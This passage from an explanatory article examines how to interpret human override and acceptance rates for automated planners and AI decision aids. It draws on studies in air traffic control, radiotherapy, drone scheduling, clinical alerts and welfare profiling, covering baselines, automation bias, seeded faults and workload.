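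Controllers tended to respond better to the optimised advice when its target distance was close to the one they usually left. In the other Italian conflict, the researchers split the controllers into two halves by how close the target was to their usual distance, and showed them advice with a written explanation that stated the target. The median change to the distance was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. Explaining the advice more fully did not make controllers more likely to accept it overall, perhaps because a stated target is easier to disagree with.

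### Four oncologists and one set of plans

In medicine, too, the override rate can depend on who reviews the plan. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* (Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues, 2022), four radiation oncologists ranked three treatment plans for each of 20 patients. Staff had made one plan by hand and two AI models had generated the others, but the oncologists didn't know which was which.

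One oncologist never preferred an AI plan to the manual one, and another did so for a single patient. The other two often preferred an AI plan. In 45–50% of cases, depending on the model, the four did not agree on whether the AI plan was worse than the manual one or at least as good. (Kneepkens and colleagues point to similar differences between reviewers in a study of prostate plans.)

The oncologists' comments suggest why their choices differed. They looked mainly at how well the radiation covered the target tissue, but the two who often chose AI plans praised the coverage at 100% of the prescribed dose, while the one who never chose them judged it at 95%. The AI plans delivered a slightly higher average dose to the target, which may have looked like an advantage by the 100% standard but not by the 95% standard. If these had been live decisions, the same planner could have had a very high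 or a moderate override rate, depending on which oncologist reviewed its plans.

All four oncologists found 90% of the manual plans clinically acceptable, compared with 90% of one model's plans and 95% of the other's. At least one oncologist objected to each of the remaining manual plans, even though staff had made them in the usual way. Without this baseline, a hospital might blame the models if its doctors objected to 5–10% of AI plans.

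### Measuring a baseline and subtracting it

A team that wants its own baseline can copy the MUFASA design. The team records people solving problems by hand, waits a few weeks, then disguises the solutions and shows them to the same people, mixed in with the planner's real proposals. The replays should appear on the same screen as the real proposals, take the same effort to refuse and arrive under a similar workload. Including colleagues' solutions also shows how many refusals come from ordinary differences between competent people. It is safest to do this in a simulator or on past cases, since an old solution may be wrong for today's situation. Solutions are also harder to disguise outside air traffic control. A delivery company, for example, can't disguise a route by rotating the map, because its drivers know the city.

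Showing people each plan twice can help separate random refusals from a lasting change of mind, which an analyst might be able to explain. If someone refuses each of their own plans independently with a 25% probability, their two answers will differ 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. If they have instead come to dislike a particular quarter of the plans, they will refuse the same ones both times. The two showings must be far enough apart that people do not remember their first answer.

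The tempting next step is to subtract the baseline from the planner's override rate. If people override 40% of the planner's proposals and 25% of their own plans, it seems that 15% of proposals suffer from a missing term. But someone who would have refused a proposal anyway can also have a good reason to refuse it, so the two groups overlap. In the notation of the previous section, and assuming that people examine every proposal, the share in which the missing term matters is

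m = (r − f) / (h − f)

Here r is the override rate, f is the baseline and h is the override rate when the missing term matters. If people always refuse proposals where the missing term matters, h is 100% and m is 20%. If they refuse only 70% of those proposals, m is 33%. Subtracting f from r gives a lower answer than either, and it is correct only if h is 100% and f is zero.

The baseline must also come from similar conditions. Suppose the team measures a baseline of 35% in a quiet simulator and then finds an override rate of 30% on busy shifts. Subtracting would give −5 percentage points, which would imply that the planner matched people's judgement better than their own plans did. In the MUFASA experiment, the difference between light and busy traffic was large enough to produce this error. A team also can't easily correct for each person separately, because individual estimates are imprecise.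 If someone rejects four of sixteen replays, their rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 50%.

### One objective for people who disagree

A baseline compares people with themselves, but most planners serve many people with one objective. Averaging their preferences may produce an objective that suits nobody. Westin and colleagues found that controllers tended to fall into two clusters according to the distance they left between aircraft. If half of them like 6 nautical miles and half like 10, the average of 8 may not suit either group. Other choices can't be averaged, such as whether to pass in front of another aircraft or behind it, because a path midway between the two would lead to a collision. Cocchioni and colleagues report that advice based on the group's preferences brought no added benefit in acceptance or agreement.

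They recommend letting the system adapt to each controller where this is safe, and suggest the target distance as a suitable setting to personalise. This makes sense only if controllers differ from one another and each is reasonably consistent. It also has a drawback in air traffic control, where controllers hand over to colleagues who must understand what they were doing and why. Kneepkens and colleagues respond to their oncologists' disagreement in nearly the opposite way, calling for more education, harmonisation and guidelines. Under that approach, the objective would represent an agreed standard, and some overrides would show that a doctor had departed from it.

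The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether the differences matter to anyone besides the reviewer. A controller's preferred margin may help that controller cope with the workload, whereas a patient has little reason to want a treatment that depends on which oncologist is working that day. An objective can also aim for plans that every reviewer finds acceptable, even if they disagree about which is best. The oncologists agreed much more about which plans were acceptable than about which was best.

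Before changing an objective, an analyst can calculate override rates for each operator as well as for the whole group. If nearly all operators refuse plans that add exposure to enemy fire more often than similar plans that don't, the objective may be missing a term for that exposure. If half refuse plans with narrow margins and the other half refuse plans with wide ones, the objective may already contain the right term, but no single weight or target will satisfy them all.

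## Overrides that never happen

When air traffic controllers refused their own solutions, the override rate made the advice look worse than it was. The opposite error is harder to see, because when someone accepts a plan they would have refused after checking it properly, the log records an ordinary acceptance. An engineer who interprets a 97% acceptance rate as approval will leave the objective unchanged.

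Some people accept a bad plan because they never notice the fault. Others notice it but accept the plan anyway, because refusing would take time or get them into trouble. A clearer display might help the first group, but it would not help the second.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it adequately against other evidence. It can cause errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it.

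A planner with a missing term can lead operators to make both errors of commission and errors of omission. If the drone planner ignores exposure to enemy fire, it may propose a route past a gun position that is plainly marked on the map. An operator who accepts the route without looking at the map makes an error of commission. If the enemy moves a gun up beside a route the drones are already flying, the planner raises no alert, because the gun doesn't affect any term in its formula. An operator who waits for alerts then makes an error of omission by leaving the drones where they are. The log records the first error as an acceptance but doesn't record the second, because the planner made no proposal.

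### Students and pilots with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic 1990s experiment on these errors. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map never were.

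The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid did not flag six of them, and six other times it made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
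| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong recommendations, and 23% followed all six. Yet students with the aid did better overall than those without it, because the aid was usually right. Similarly, a team that accepts nearly everything from a good planner may be better off than a team without one, while still missing most of the planner's faults.

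The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in recommending the right response, but on average they estimated each figure at about 82%. So an operator who says in a questionnaire that the planner is often wrong may still not be checking its plans.

The students had little at stake, but airline pilots made similar errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

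The obvious remedies had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, again with six silent failures and six wrong recommendations. Neither a second person watching the instruments nor the word "Verify" added to every recommendation made a difference to either kind of error. Students ordered to verify everything followed an average of 3.31 wrong recommendations, against 3.84 for those who knew only that they could verify, a difference too small to rule out chance. Explaining automation bias to students lowered the average to 2.59 but had no effect on missed events.

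One reason may be that these errors don't all have the same cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because of this, and argue that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address some of the causes. For anyone reading an override log, then, a rule requiring operators to check every plan is poor evidence that they do.

### Faulty plans that looked fine

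The students could have caught each wrong recommendation by glancing at a gauge. A plan takes more work to check because the reader has to imagine what each step will do.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were faulty. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out.

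About half of the participants (127) could not edit the plans. For each plan, they said whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The published proportions work out as follows:

| Task | Plan | Did not trust the plan | Correct results when the assistant worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Faulty | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 16% | 78% |
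| Television repair | Faulty | 6% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 5% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

These participants distrusted faulty plans in 48 of 381 judgements and correct plans in 48 of 381. By this measure, their distrust did not indicate which plans were faulty.

The count somewhat understates how well people judged the plans. The faulty credit card plan usually produced the right result anyway, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan was correct, but the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The fairest comparison is between the currency plan, which never worked, and the alarm plan, which nearly always did. People distrusted the currency plan about three times as often as the alarm plan, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but 84% still trusted the currency plan.

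The other 121 participants could add, delete, reword or split steps, and 104 of them edited at least one plan. To repair the currency plan, they needed to split one step in two. A tutorial had explained that each step should contain one action, but only 14 of the 121 ended up with both transactions done correctly. Editing also made all three correct plans worse on average. When the assistant carried out the alarm plan by itself, it succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time with plans that people had been free to edit.

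Most people in this group missed the worst fault in the plans, and some of their edits introduced new ones. One participant admitted to having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". An engineer who saw plenty of overrides in the group's log might still conclude that people were examining the plans closely.

Some features of the experiment probably lowered the catch rate. Participants earned a bonus of only 5 pence for each good plan or correct result, and the money that went missing was not theirs. The faults also concerned how the assistant would interpret a step, which an ordinary user has little reason to know. Someone whose planner omits a term has an advantage in noticing the fault, because they at least know what they care about. All three faulty plans came from tasks that people had rated as riskier, so the effect of the fault can't be separated from the effect of the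 task.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

One might expect professionals with relevant training to do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The doctors had trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the language model's recommendations. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, one group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in some cases, and the other group's did not.

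The health-care newsletter AI-Rx reports that each doctor diagnosed six cases and that the first group got wrong recommendations on three of them. That group's average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the whole 11.6-point gap came from the other three, where wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 23 points.

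On that assumption, the doctors still scored about 62% on the cases with wrong advice, so they had not simply copied it. But the scores don't measure how many errors they caught, because a doctor who never opened a recommendation would score well on that case without catching anything. Both groups had access to the model, so the gap between their scores measures the harm from its errors and doesn't show whether doctors would have done better without it.

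The trial gives a planner reason not to assume that experts will reject wrong advice. A hospital that recorded only whether its doctors had consulted the model and what they finally diagnosed would find many cases in which doctor and model agreed. In some of them, the doctor would have abandoned the right answer because of the model's advice.

### Seeing the fault and complying anyway

In these experiments nobody punished a participant for disagreeing with the machine. At work, somebody might.

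From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, or profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The program scored each person on 24 data items, including age, gender, disability and answers to an interview. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, 2% were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile faced the most serious difficulties, and in practice local centres offered them little.

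The profiling program was meant to advise clerks, who could change its result. Early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Despite this acceptance rate of about 99%, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work in the government's own evaluation, and 80% said it should be changed.

AlgorithmWatch says the rate was low mainly because clerks lacked time, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In the override model, lack of time lowers the examination rate, while fear of repercussions discourages clerks from intervening even when they have examined the case.

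Some disagreement may also be missing from the log. Clerks had to match an open answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 fixed options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option and accepted the new result, and the system would have counted an acceptance. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in some places adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, but it doesn't say how or how often.

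In many offices, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected contextual influences, which it groups under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The system ended for reasons unrelated to its override rate. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have set the scope of the data without an act of parliament. The government then moved to abolish the system.

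A US lawsuit alleges much harsher pressure. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the nH Predict program to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, the estates of two patients alleged that the company used these estimates to cut off coverage for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. The news site STAT reported that month that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

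UnitedHealth denies this. It says the program does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. It also says that coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the suit has no merit. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

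If managers did set such a target, close agreement between predicted and actual stays would mainly show how well they enforced it. Appeals give a different measure of error. According to the complaint, more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, the overturn rate is not the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

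An organisation can look for this kind of pressure by asking people what they would have decided if nobody were checking. Suppose clerks review 200 old cases anonymously, under the usual time limit, and disagree with the computed category in 60 (30%). If they override only 1% of similar live cases, lack of time can't explain the difference, because the limit was the same. The organisation could gather similar evidence during ordinary work by adding a button that lets people record disagreement and still go ahead with the plan, provided supervisors can't trace who pressed it.

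### Estimating how many proposals people examine

An analyst needs the examination rate to find out how much of an acceptance rate is due to inattention. Software can narrow the range of possible values for the examination rate, but can't measure it directly.

Viewing time gives a tighter upper limit on the share of proposals examined than a count of opened screens does. Suppose a practised drone operator needs at least eight seconds to compare two schedules. Out of 1,000 proposals, operators open the comparison screen for 700 and keep it open for at least eight seconds for 550. They examined at most 55% of the proposals. The eight-second minimum should come from timing people who have to answer questions about the schedules afterwards, because a guess that is too high would count quick, competent readers as inattentive.

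Records of which details operators opened show which parts of a plan they could have judged. If exposure to enemy fire appears only on a map behind a second button, and operators press that button for 200 of 1,000 proposals, they could have noticed exposure from the map in only 20% of cases, however long they studied the rest of the plan. They may sometimes have known about the enemy from another source, but a low override rate still may not mean that they were indifferent to exposure.

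Neither measure shows that anyone was thinking about the plan. To test this, the analyst can mix plans with a known fault into the real proposals and count how many of the faulty plans people catch. The experiments with the students and the doctors used the same method. In a working system, the software must stop any accepted faulty plans from being carried out. Otherwise, the test must take place in a simulator.

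### When people catch 40 of 100 seeded faults

Suppose the analyst seeds 100 plans that each add five minutes of needless exposure. Operators refuse 40 of them and give exposure as the reason. Refusals for reasons unrelated to the fault are not counted. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50% if the decisions are independent.

Operators can catch a fault only in a plan they examine, so they must examine at least 40% of the seeded plans, apart from sampling error. If they treat seeded and real plans alike, the viewing times imply that they examine at most 55%. They therefore catch between 73% and 100% of the seeded faults in the plans they examine. In this example, most of the misses come from plans that nobody examined, so getting operators to open the comparison screen would help more than showing exposure more clearly on it.

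The catch rate can also correct the record of real proposals. During the same period, operators see 2,000 real plans and refuse 60 of them because of exposure, a rate of 3%. If they catch 40% of such faults, then

number of real faults = 60 / 0.40 = 150

So 7.5% of the plans had the fault, and operators accepted 90 of those faulty plans. With the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the number of faulty plans could be anywhere from about 120 to 194.

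This calculation assumes that real and seeded faults are equally visible. If operators caught 10% of the real ones, the same 60 refusals would imply 600 faulty plans, and if they caught 80%, the refusals would imply 75. The field log would look the same in both cases, because it contains only the faults that operators caught.

Skitka's results show that this assumption can fail badly. The same students, using the same gauges, noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce but resisted only 35% of its wrong recommendations. Anyone who used the 59% rate to estimate the number of wrong recommendations from the number resisted would have underestimated it by about 40%.

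When the objective is missing a term, the real faults are likely to be harder to see than the seeded ones. An analyst can seed only faults they have already thought of, and tends to choose ones with a clear right answer. Designers usually build the screen around the quantities in the formula, so a consideration the formula omits may not appear on it. The real faults could also be easier to see, if a cautious analyst seeds only slight faults while the planner makes gross ones. Operators who learn about the seeding may look harder at everything, and the measured catch rate will then be higher than the rate in the months before the test.

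The analyst can weaken the assumption by seeding faults of several sizes, in both quiet and busy periods, and measuring the catch rate for each size. The analyst can then calculate the exposure of every real plan, group the refusals by size, and divide the number in each group by the catch rate for that size. If operators catch 20% of faults that add two minutes of exposure and 70% of those that add ten, 30 refusals in each group would imply 150 small faults and about 43 large ones. A pooled catch rate of 45% would give about 67 of each.

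When a seeded fault is a matter of preference, an operator may notice it and still accept the plan. The students' gauges showed whether a recommendation was wrong, but an operator may think the mission is worth five more minutes under fire. The analyst can ask a sample of operators how much exposure a seeded plan added, right after they accept it. Those who answer correctly saw the fault and chose to accept it, so their decisions should not be counted as failures of attention.

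## Overrides caused by distrust, workload and high stakes

The override rate can also change even when the objective stays the same, because operators are busier, trust the machine less, or are making decisions for a real patient rather than in an exercise.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In the OPS-USERS test bed, a flashing button signals that the planner has found a better schedule. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared limits of one prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The objective function was the same at every rate.

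Faster prompting raised the operators' workload and led to worse mission performance. At least a third of the operators ignored the prompts. Those who did so and asked for new schedules at their own, faster pace had a higher workload and worse results than those who went along with the planner. The slowest rate did not suit people either, because they generally could not wait the full 120 seconds. (The journal printed an *Erratum* by Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) in its next issue, but members of the same group repeated the main findings in 2012.)

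Participants with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general also tended to perform poorly, while those with video game experience cooperated more with the planner and did better. These traits are unrelated to the planner's formula, but both could affect how many of its proposals people look at. The experimenters could not assign the traits, so gamers may have done better only because they were quicker with the controls.

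In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial that could set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each operator ran three 15-minute missions, one starting from each of the original intervals. Operators used the dial in 62% of missions.

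| Interval at the start of the mission | 30 s | 45 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed it (of 29) | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Median of the operators' average intervals | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |

Many operators stayed at or near the interval they started with, but the starting interval made no significant difference to how often, on average, they opened the screen that compares schedules. The spread in how often they opened it was twice as wide when missions began at 120 seconds as when they began at 30.

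If people check plans at their own pace, the share of prompts they ignore depends on how often the planner prompts them. Suppose an operator opens the comparison screen every 45 seconds, or 20 times in a 15-minute mission. If the planner prompts every 120 seconds, the operator could respond to all of the roughly seven prompts. If it prompts every 30 seconds, there are up to 30 prompts, and the operator would ignore at least ten. The share of ignored prompts would rise from zero to a third without any change in the operator's opinion of the plans.

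### Whether low scores show bad judgement

The operators who ignored the planner did worse, but, like Forest's six participants, they may have had aims that the score didn't measure. In the follow-up, the experimenters measured the area searched, the targets found, the time spent tracking targets and the hostile targets destroyed, so keeping the vehicles out of danger did not raise an operator's score.

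The follow-up gives some evidence that frequent prompts harm performance. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them least in missions that began with 30-second prompts, and they searched no more of the area in those missions. A difference in aims is an unlikely explanation, because the same people flew all three missions and did not choose the starting interval. They were also no busier in the missions that began with 30-second prompts, since they spent about the same share of their time on tasks in all three. But they may have spent more of that time comparing schedules and less of it identifying targets.

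When operators choose how often to replan, which of them did better depends more on the measure of performance. In an earlier account of the follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) reported that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. Suppose one operator destroys eight targets and tracks targets 70% of the time, while another destroys six and tracks them 80% of the time. They did equally well if each target destroyed is worth five percentage points of tracking, and the first did better if it is worth more. The later paper found that the average interval between prompts did not correlate with any of the four performance measures, so this trade-off appeared with how often operators replanned but not with how often they were prompted.

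Operators can also improve results on the designers' own measures. In another experiment with the test bed, Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but not significantly on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. An operator who is right to redirect a search may therefore still be wrong to rearrange the timetable.

An analyst who suspects that operators are pursuing another aim can check whether something else improves as their scores fall. If the operators who refuse most proposals also keep their drones out of enemy fire, they may be accepting lower scores to protect them. If nothing improves, distraction or distrust is more likely.

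A missing term in the formula can also add to the operator's workload. When the formula omits something the operator wants, the repeated editing that Clare described leaves less time to examine the next proposal.

### Reminders that keep coming back

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that medical record systems sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, which recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

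Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as repeated when the same clinician saw it more than once for the same patient within a year.

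These are relative changes in acceptance, and they look smaller when expressed as override rates. If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders, one more reminder per visit would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, but the override rate would rise only from 80% to 86%. An analyst should therefore track the acceptance rate as well when most proposals are overridden.

Ancker and colleagues found that how much clinicians had to deal with in each visit mattered, but the number of patients and visits per year made no detectable difference. Annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was in any particular hour, and the study had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

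The results compare different clinicians, so dismissing reminders may lead to more reminders, rather than the reverse. If a dismissed reminder returns at the patient's next visit, clinicians who dismiss more reminders will also receive more reminders and more repeats. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats when they had dismissed the original reminder and 52% when they had accepted it. Fatigue could explain the higher figure, but clinicians could also have already decided, correctly, that the reminder did not suit the patient.

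A planner that repeats refused plans can inflate its override rate in the same way. Suppose an operator refuses 10 of 100 different plans, and the planner proposes each of those ten four more times. If the operator refuses them every time, the log contains 50 refusals out of 140 proposals. The override rate is then 36% instead of 10%, although the operator still objects to only ten plans. Counting each distinct plan once would avoid this.

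The override rate also depends on the mix of proposals. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant drug alerts. This could have happened even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to alerts than before. If the hospital had removed half of all alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those, the rate would have fallen from 93 out of 100 to 43 out of 50, which is 86%.

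Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians gradually stop noticing an alert. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65, and patients who came late in the season may already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, but the results don't support the idea that clinicians come to ignore every alert over time.

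### What happens when nobody looks

These reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, often for another purpose. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Dismissing the alert is the quickest way to get back to that goal.

Polish job-centre clerks were also short of time, but they overrode fewer than 1% of the computer's profiles, because a profile stood unless a clerk changed it. The two settings differ in many ways, but we would expect this contrast if busy people do whatever takes the least effort, whether that means accepting a plan that runs unless somebody stops it or dismissing an alert that blocks their work.

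In the earlier formula for the override rate, this default determines *b*, the share of unexamined proposals that people refuse. The inattentive team examined 20% of proposals and refused half of those. Its override rate is therefore

r = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × b

The override rate is 10% if all unexamined plans go ahead (b = 0) and 90% if people dismiss them all (b = 1), even though the objective and the team's opinion of the plans are the same in both cases.

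The default also reverses the effect of workload:

| Proposals examined | Override rate if unexamined plans run (b = 0) | Override rate if people dismiss them (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |

When a busy period cuts the examination rate from 40% to 20%, the override rate halves under the first default and rises under the second. An engineer who knew only that the override rate had changed could not tell whether people were paying more attention or less.

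Some systems allow a third outcome, in which nobody responds to a proposal. An OPS-USERS operator who ignores a proposal keeps the current schedule, so the vehicles do not carry out the proposal, but this is not strictly an override because no one acted to stop it. The inattentive team examines a fifth of the proposals and accepts half of those, so its acceptance rate would be 10%. An analyst would report an override rate of 10% by counting only the team's refusals, or 90% by also counting the proposals it ignored.

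A team could estimate how many proposals people examine by varying the default. For a random half of low-risk proposals, the plan would run unless someone stopped it, and for the other half it would lapse unless someone approved it. People who examine a proposal should mostly make the same decision under either rule, so any difference in the share that goes ahead would come mainly from proposals nobody examined. For the inattentive team, 90% would go ahead under the first rule and 10% under the second, a difference of 80 percentage points, which means the team does not examine 80% of proposals.

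This estimate would be somewhat too high, because the default also affects people who do examine the plan. It takes effort to refuse a plan that runs automatically or to accept one that needs approval. In the earlier model, an operator who sees the exposure to enemy fire refuses plan A 82% of the time if refusing takes one point of effort, and 95% of the time if accepting does. The same change would raise the refusal rate for a harmless plan that gains four points from 2% to 10%.

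### Choosing a plan for a real patient

People may also choose differently when their decision has consequences. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (McIntosh, Conroy et al., 2021) tested this at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. For each patient, oncologists compared a plan made by a machine-learning algorithm with one made by staff. The algorithm found the most similar patients among 99 earlier cases and inferred the new treatment from theirs, according to the centre's hospital network (UHN, 2021).

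The oncologists did not know which plan came from the machine. In the first phase, they judged plans for 50 patients who had already received treatment, so their choices affected nobody. In the second phase, they chose plans for another 50 patients who were about to start treatment, and those patients received the chosen plans.

| | Simulation | Live treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made plan clinically acceptable | 92% | 86% |
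| Machine-made plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

Oncologists passed over 17% of machine-made plans in the first phase and 39% in the second, though they still found most of these plans acceptable. Assuming they chose only plans they found acceptable, the share of machine-made plans that were acceptable but not chosen rose from 9% to 25%. With 50 patients in each phase, the 95% confidence interval for this 16-point rise is about 2 to 30 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

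Distrust of machines is an unlikely explanation, because the oncologists did not know who or what had made each plan. It could have influenced their decisions only if they recognised the machine's plans by their style. Differences between the patients may have contributed, although the two groups were similar in demographics and disease characteristics.

The human plans may also have improved. In the simulation, oncologists compared the machine-made plans with plans from past treatments. In the live phase, staff made new plans, perhaps with more experience, or with more care because they knew about the study. Better human plans would lower the share of machine-made plans that oncologists chose but barely change the share they found acceptable, which is roughly what happened. Comparing the acceptability of the human plans in the two phases would help to test this.

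Otherwise, the oncologists probably judged differently. They may have looked more closely when a patient's health was at stake and noticed faults they had missed in the simulation. The live choices would then be better evidence of what the algorithm lacks. Or they may have become more cautious and favoured plans that resembled their usual practice, in which case the simulation may have given the fairer comparison. Purdie, one of the study's leaders, told UHN that doctors' judgement may change when they feel patient care is at stake, but this fits both explanations. If a panel that did not know the oncologists' choices reviewed the plans they did not choose and found the faults they had named, closer scrutiny would be the more likely cause.

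Acceptance later rose, and UHN reports that the centre now uses machine-made plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with the process took more than two years. During that time, the team consulted the oncologists and showed them how well the plans performed, which may have increased their trust. But the team also kept refining the program, so the plans may have improved.

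### Telling these causes from a missing term

Queue length is a good place to start, because many systems already record it. The analyst can divide the log by how many tasks were waiting and then by whether the candidate term was at stake. Two invented logs show what to look for:

| | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| **Log 1:** proposals that add exposure | 60% | 30% |
| **Log 1:** other proposals | 6% | 3% |
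| **Log 2:** proposals that add exposure | 10% | 25% |
| **Log 2:** other proposals | 10% | 25% |

In log 1, all override rates halve when the queue is long, as they would if operators examined half as many plans. Operators still override proposals that add exposure ten times as often as the others, so exposure probably matters to them. In log 2, overrides depend on the queue and not on exposure. Operators may be dismissing proposals to save time, and adding an exposure term to the objective would not stop them.

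Time of day is harder to interpret, because conditions change along with fatigue. If operators override more proposals at night, they may be tired, or the enemy may be more active after dark. Overlapping shifts help separate these explanations. At 2 p.m., an operator in the first hour of a shift and another in the eighth hour face the same enemy. If the operator in the eighth hour overrides more proposals of the same kind, fatigue is a likely reason.

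After a conspicuous failure, the analyst should check which overrides increase. Ancker and colleagues point out that false alarms make people less responsive to later alarms, and a bad plan may have a similar effect on trust. Suppose an engine fault crashes a drone. If the crash damaged trust in the planner, operators will probably refuse more proposals of every kind, including plans for the boat, and the increase should fade as the planner proves reliable again. If enemy fire brought the drone down instead, operators may have realised that the planner ignores exposure. They would then refuse mainly proposals that add exposure, and would keep doing so until the objective changes.

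Differences between individual operators can also point to distrust or habit. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, although both used the same system. There were only 19 nurse practitioners, however, and the two groups accepted similar shares of the reminders. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on drug alerts because they have less training in pharmacology.

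To allow for such differences, an analyst can give each operator a separate starting point in the logistic model:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = αᵢ + k × (v × minutes avoided − L)

Here αᵢ is operator *i*'s general readiness to refuse, whether it comes from distrust, habit or the effort of intervening. The weight on exposure, *v*, now depends on how each operator treats different kinds of proposal. Take two operators who both deduct 3 points per minute of exposure, one of whom trusts the planner less:

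| | Trusting operator (α = −0.75) | Distrustful operator (α = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses plan A (12 points better, 5 more minutes of exposure) | 82% | 97% |
| Refuses a plan 4 points better, with the same exposure | 2% | 15% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 41 | 7 |
| Difference in log-odds | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The difference in log-odds is the same for both operators, although the ratio makes the distrustful operator seem to care much less about exposure. The model therefore separates a general dislike of the planner from an objection to one kind of plan.

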